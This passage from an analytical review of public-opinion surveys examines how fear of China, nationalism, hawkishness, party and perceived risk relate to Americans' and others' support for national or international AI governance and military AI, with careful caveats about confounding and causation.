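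Comparing each option with "none of the above" can be misleading, because a rating may predict whether people have a view as well as which view they hold. In the clearest case, people who rated American leadership as more important had higher odds of choosing every option, even oversight by a foreign government (0.242), over "none of the above". These people presumably just have more opinions about AI, as Sargent and colleagues suggest.

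Subtracting one coefficient from another avoids this problem because it compares two options directly. For concern about China, the difference between the US government and a multinational partnership is 0.135 − (−0.046) = 0.181, so a ten-point increase in concern multiplies the odds of preferring the US government to the partnership by about 6. For the importance of American leadership, the same calculation gives about 2. Fear of a Chinese lead therefore seems to move people towards the US government more than the desire for an American lead does. Sargent and colleagues do not report a significance test for these differences, so the direction matters more than the exact ratio.

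By contrast, people who consider monitoring more important are more likely to prefer a multinational partnership to the US government. A ten-point increase in its rated importance multiplies the odds of that preference by about 2.6. Many Americans are both very worried about China and strongly in favor of monitoring, so the two predictors work in opposite directions for them.

Differences by age also suggest that patriotism does not clearly go with a preference for keeping AI within the US. Older people care most about American leadership in AI, yet baby boomers and the generation before them were more likely than Generation Z to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and no more likely to choose the US government.

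Sargent and colleagues conclude that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans will accept governance by institutions outside the United States. Their results are more encouraging, because they detected no link between worry about China and rejecting a multinational partnership. The result might have been different if the partnership had explicitly included China.

### Why these links may not be causes

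Respondents who feared China may have differed from the rest in other ways, because fear was not randomly assigned. The model controls for income, sex and generation, but not for party, political ideology, education or general trust in government. Any of these could affect both the fear and the choice.

Party is the most likely explanation. Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI, and in spring 2025, when Donald Trump was president, they also had more trust in the United States to regulate it. A made-up example shows how party alone could create a link between fear of China and choosing the US government. Suppose a sample has 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. Among the Republicans, 80 worry about China, and 40% choose the US government whether they worry or not. Among the Democrats, 40 worry and 20% choose the government, again regardless of worry. In the whole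 sample, 33% of the worried people (40 of 120) would choose the government, compared with 25% of the others (20 of 80), even though fear of China changed nobody's answer.

The causation might also run in the other direction. People who trust the US government may take its warnings about China more seriously and so worry more. In that case, reassuring them about China would not make them want less government involvement.

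The two ratings about rivalry are also correlated, at 0.56. The model includes both, so the coefficient for concern about China compares people who place the same importance on American leadership but differ in how much they worry about China. This is a fairly unusual comparison, and the coefficients could change if the model left out one of the ratings.

People can worry about China as a rival without objecting to everything Chinese. RAND notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in the American Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults report using TikTok. These users may not be the people who worry most. Still, rating China as a serious worry is weak evidence that someone would reject a useful agreement just to keep China at a distance.

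### Hawkishness and support for military AI

Hawkishness, the readiness to use military force, is different from both nationalism and isolationism. Jungherr and colleagues measured it in January 2026 through an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated a set of statements. One said that war is sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests, and another, scored in reverse, said that military force is never justified.

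Other questions covered confidence in the international order, such as whether international rules and cooperation help to secure peace, and trust in China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. The outcome variable was how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Nearly all the scales ran from 1 to 7.

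| Predictor | Change in support for each extra point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as beneficial to society | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Hawkishness | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Seeing AI as risky | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| Trust in the three powers combined | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.00 |

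Support differs by about one point on the seven-point scale between the least and the most hawkish people, all else being equal. It differs by 2.7 points between those who see the least and the most benefit in AI. Views of AI therefore predict support more strongly than views of war do, even when the question is about war.

People with more confidence in the international order were more likely to want military AI. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people with little confidence in the order would feel less protected by rules. Perhaps people who believe in the order also believe that strong armies uphold it, which would be a natural view in a NATO country since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

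Another possible explanation is that some people pick high numbers whatever the question. That habit would produce positive links with confidence in the order, with AI's benefits and with AI's risks, as the survey found. The reversed statement makes the habit less likely to explain the hawkishness result. For the link with perceived risk, the habit is a simpler explanation than a belief that AI is strategically necessary.

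Trust in China, the predictor most relevant to fear of China, had no clear link with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. If fear of China were leading Americans or Taiwanese to support military AI, those who trusted China least should have been the most supportive. However, a link may be hard to detect in a country where nearly everyone distrusts China, because trust varies too little between people.

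Trust in the other two powers did correlate with support in six countries. Support was higher among people who trusted Russia less in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, and among people who trusted the United States more in the United States and the United Kingdom. The strongest link was only 0.06 per point. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covers 27 combinations of country and power. Six clear links are more than chance would usually produce, but one of them could easily be a fluke.

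The survey had no question about a treaty limiting military AI, and someone who approves of military AI may still want to limit it. One of the hawkish statements was that the country should do everything in its power to prevent attacks by expansionist states. A person who agrees could want better weapons, or a treaty that deprives those states of theirs. Campaigners for arms limits also can't assume that people who believe in international rules will support them, since those people were slightly more supportive of military AI than others.

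The public's moral objections are a stronger basis for a ban on fully autonomous weapons than for broader limits on military AI. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions did not predict views of military AI in general, but it clearly predicted lower support for the system that kills without human intervention. That system was the least popular of the six uses, though average support for it fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89 out of 7. The question described the system as defensive, which probably raised support. A treaty that exempted defensive systems might be more acceptable to hawks, but inspectors would have to distinguish defensive drones from offensive ones.

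### Distrust on both sides of the rivalry

Pew's figures on trust in governments to regulate AI left out opinion in China. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) fills part of that gap with parallel surveys in China and the United States. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival country least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. Chinese respondents may have overstated their trust in their own government out of caution, but that would not obviously explain why they ranked the United States last.

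A treaty between the two countries would therefore start with distrust on both sides. Each public would most trust the inspectors that the other trusted least. Actors that both publics rank in the middle look like better candidates, particularly research institutes, since Americans have long preferred scientists to officials for this kind of work.

Li also found that people who support international cooperation, and people who see AI as good for society, trusted a broad range of actors more, including the rival. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits may help narrow the gap. That might work, but the surveys show only that these attitudes are correlated, so such messages may not make suspicious people more trusting.

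### Foreign workers and foreign AI

Nationalism has long shaped the politics of trade and immigration, and it might fuel a similar backlash against AI. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues tested whether people respond to AI as they do to globalization. In a conjoint experiment, 6,000 Americans and Canadians judged scenarios in which either generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) changed employment and prices.

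Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, and the preference was strongest among Democrats. Support for AI varied more among Republicans and Canadians. In every scenario, respondents cared at least as much about prices as about jobs. The scenarios varied the effects on jobs and prices separately, so a belief that AI destroys fewer jobs doesn't fully explain the preference for it. Many people seem to mind a loss more when foreigners gain from it.

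Wu (2021) argues in *Misattributed blame?* that people tend to blame immigrants and workers abroad for economic troubles and overlook technology's role. In a survey of 3,500 Americans described by McGill University (2026), respondents were more likely to favour authoritarian leaders when companies moved jobs overseas than when automation threatened jobs, even though automation tends to destroy more of them.

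Nationalists may have little interest in limiting AI as such if they find it easier to forgive a machine than a foreigner. Their interest could grow if they saw Chinese AI in particular as the danger. They might then support a treaty that restrained China, but they might equally prefer to ban Chinese models without restricting American ones.

In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) argues that the same nationalist feeling, which researchers call techno-nationalism, can turn people against foreign AI and in favour of their own country's. The paper's examples, which include a hardware company under sanctions and a celebrated domestic AI agent, suggest that the home country is China. In a preregistered experiment, messages presenting technology as a national threat significantly lowered positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. In another experiment, the same model was described as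 domestic, as the product of a rival power or as the work of an international open-source community. Cheng concludes from the project as a whole that people judge AI by its origin as well as by what it can do.

Reminders of rivalry may also make people less protective of their data. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a randomised online experiment in which some Chinese internet users read about AI competition with the United States, or about American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Afterwards they were more willing to share their data with private companies. The effect was concentrated among men and college-educated people, and the researchers take this as a sign that nationalism was responsible. That is a reasonable guess, but men and graduates also differ from other people in other ways that could explain the effect.

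The result matters for AI agreements because data protection was the most popular subject for a global agreement in the six-country experiment by Gallego and colleagues. If competition makes people less worried about privacy in their own country, it could weaken support for even this relatively uncontroversial type of agreement. This is a guess, because the competition experiment included no questions about international rules.

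Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that people in the North American survey who expect AI to replace workers are more likely to favour immigration restrictions and taxes on robots, and tend to be more conservative. Those who expect AI to help workers favour retraining and social insurance, and tend to be more liberal. Restricting immigration would not stop AI from replacing workers, but it may appeal as a general form of protection. This suggests that fear of AI can feed nationalism as well as result from it. Greater regulatory oversight, by contrast, was popular in both parties.

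### Party and perceived risk

Party cues, the positions people pick up from politicians they like, could explain some of the apparent influence of nationalism. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study by the same North American team, in which beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides. The findings suggest that politicians could easily exploit these differences. Change Research also found that Republican voters were more opposed to AI regulation than Democrats or independents.

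Party only partly explains the wish to beat China. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, the oldest and youngest adults differed more than Republicans and Democrats did on the importance of American leadership in AI. Leaders of both parties have also presented China as a danger. Trump has called for global dominance in AI, and Joe Biden stressed keeping the technology away from adversaries such as China. So a Democrat who follows party leaders would have heard much the same warning about China as a Republican, though less about dominance.

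Perceived risk is a better predictor than political leaning of whether people want AI rules at all. Across their seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no significant difference.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of whether people judged AI to be good for humanity, and it was among the leading predictors in every sample. The researchers also sorted people into eleven groups by their broader values, leaving out their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49% to 62% across these groups, so values made some difference, but people with very different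 values could be almost equally positive about AI.

People who want rules for AI do not necessarily want other countries to help make them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, perceived risk mattered mainly for the preference for safety. The RAND survey is less consistent with this distinction, because people who cared most about monitoring, and who presumably saw more risk, were much more likely to choose a multinational partnership. RAND's monitoring question described systems that rival or exceed human abilities, and these respondents may think that no single government should be trusted with them. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, where a national regulator may seem good enough.

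Warnings about the most capable systems may therefore raise support for international agreements more than warnings about AI in general, but RAND's model does not measure perceived risk directly. None of these studies includes nationalism, party and perceived risk in the same model of support for a specific AI treaty, so their separate contributions are still unknown.
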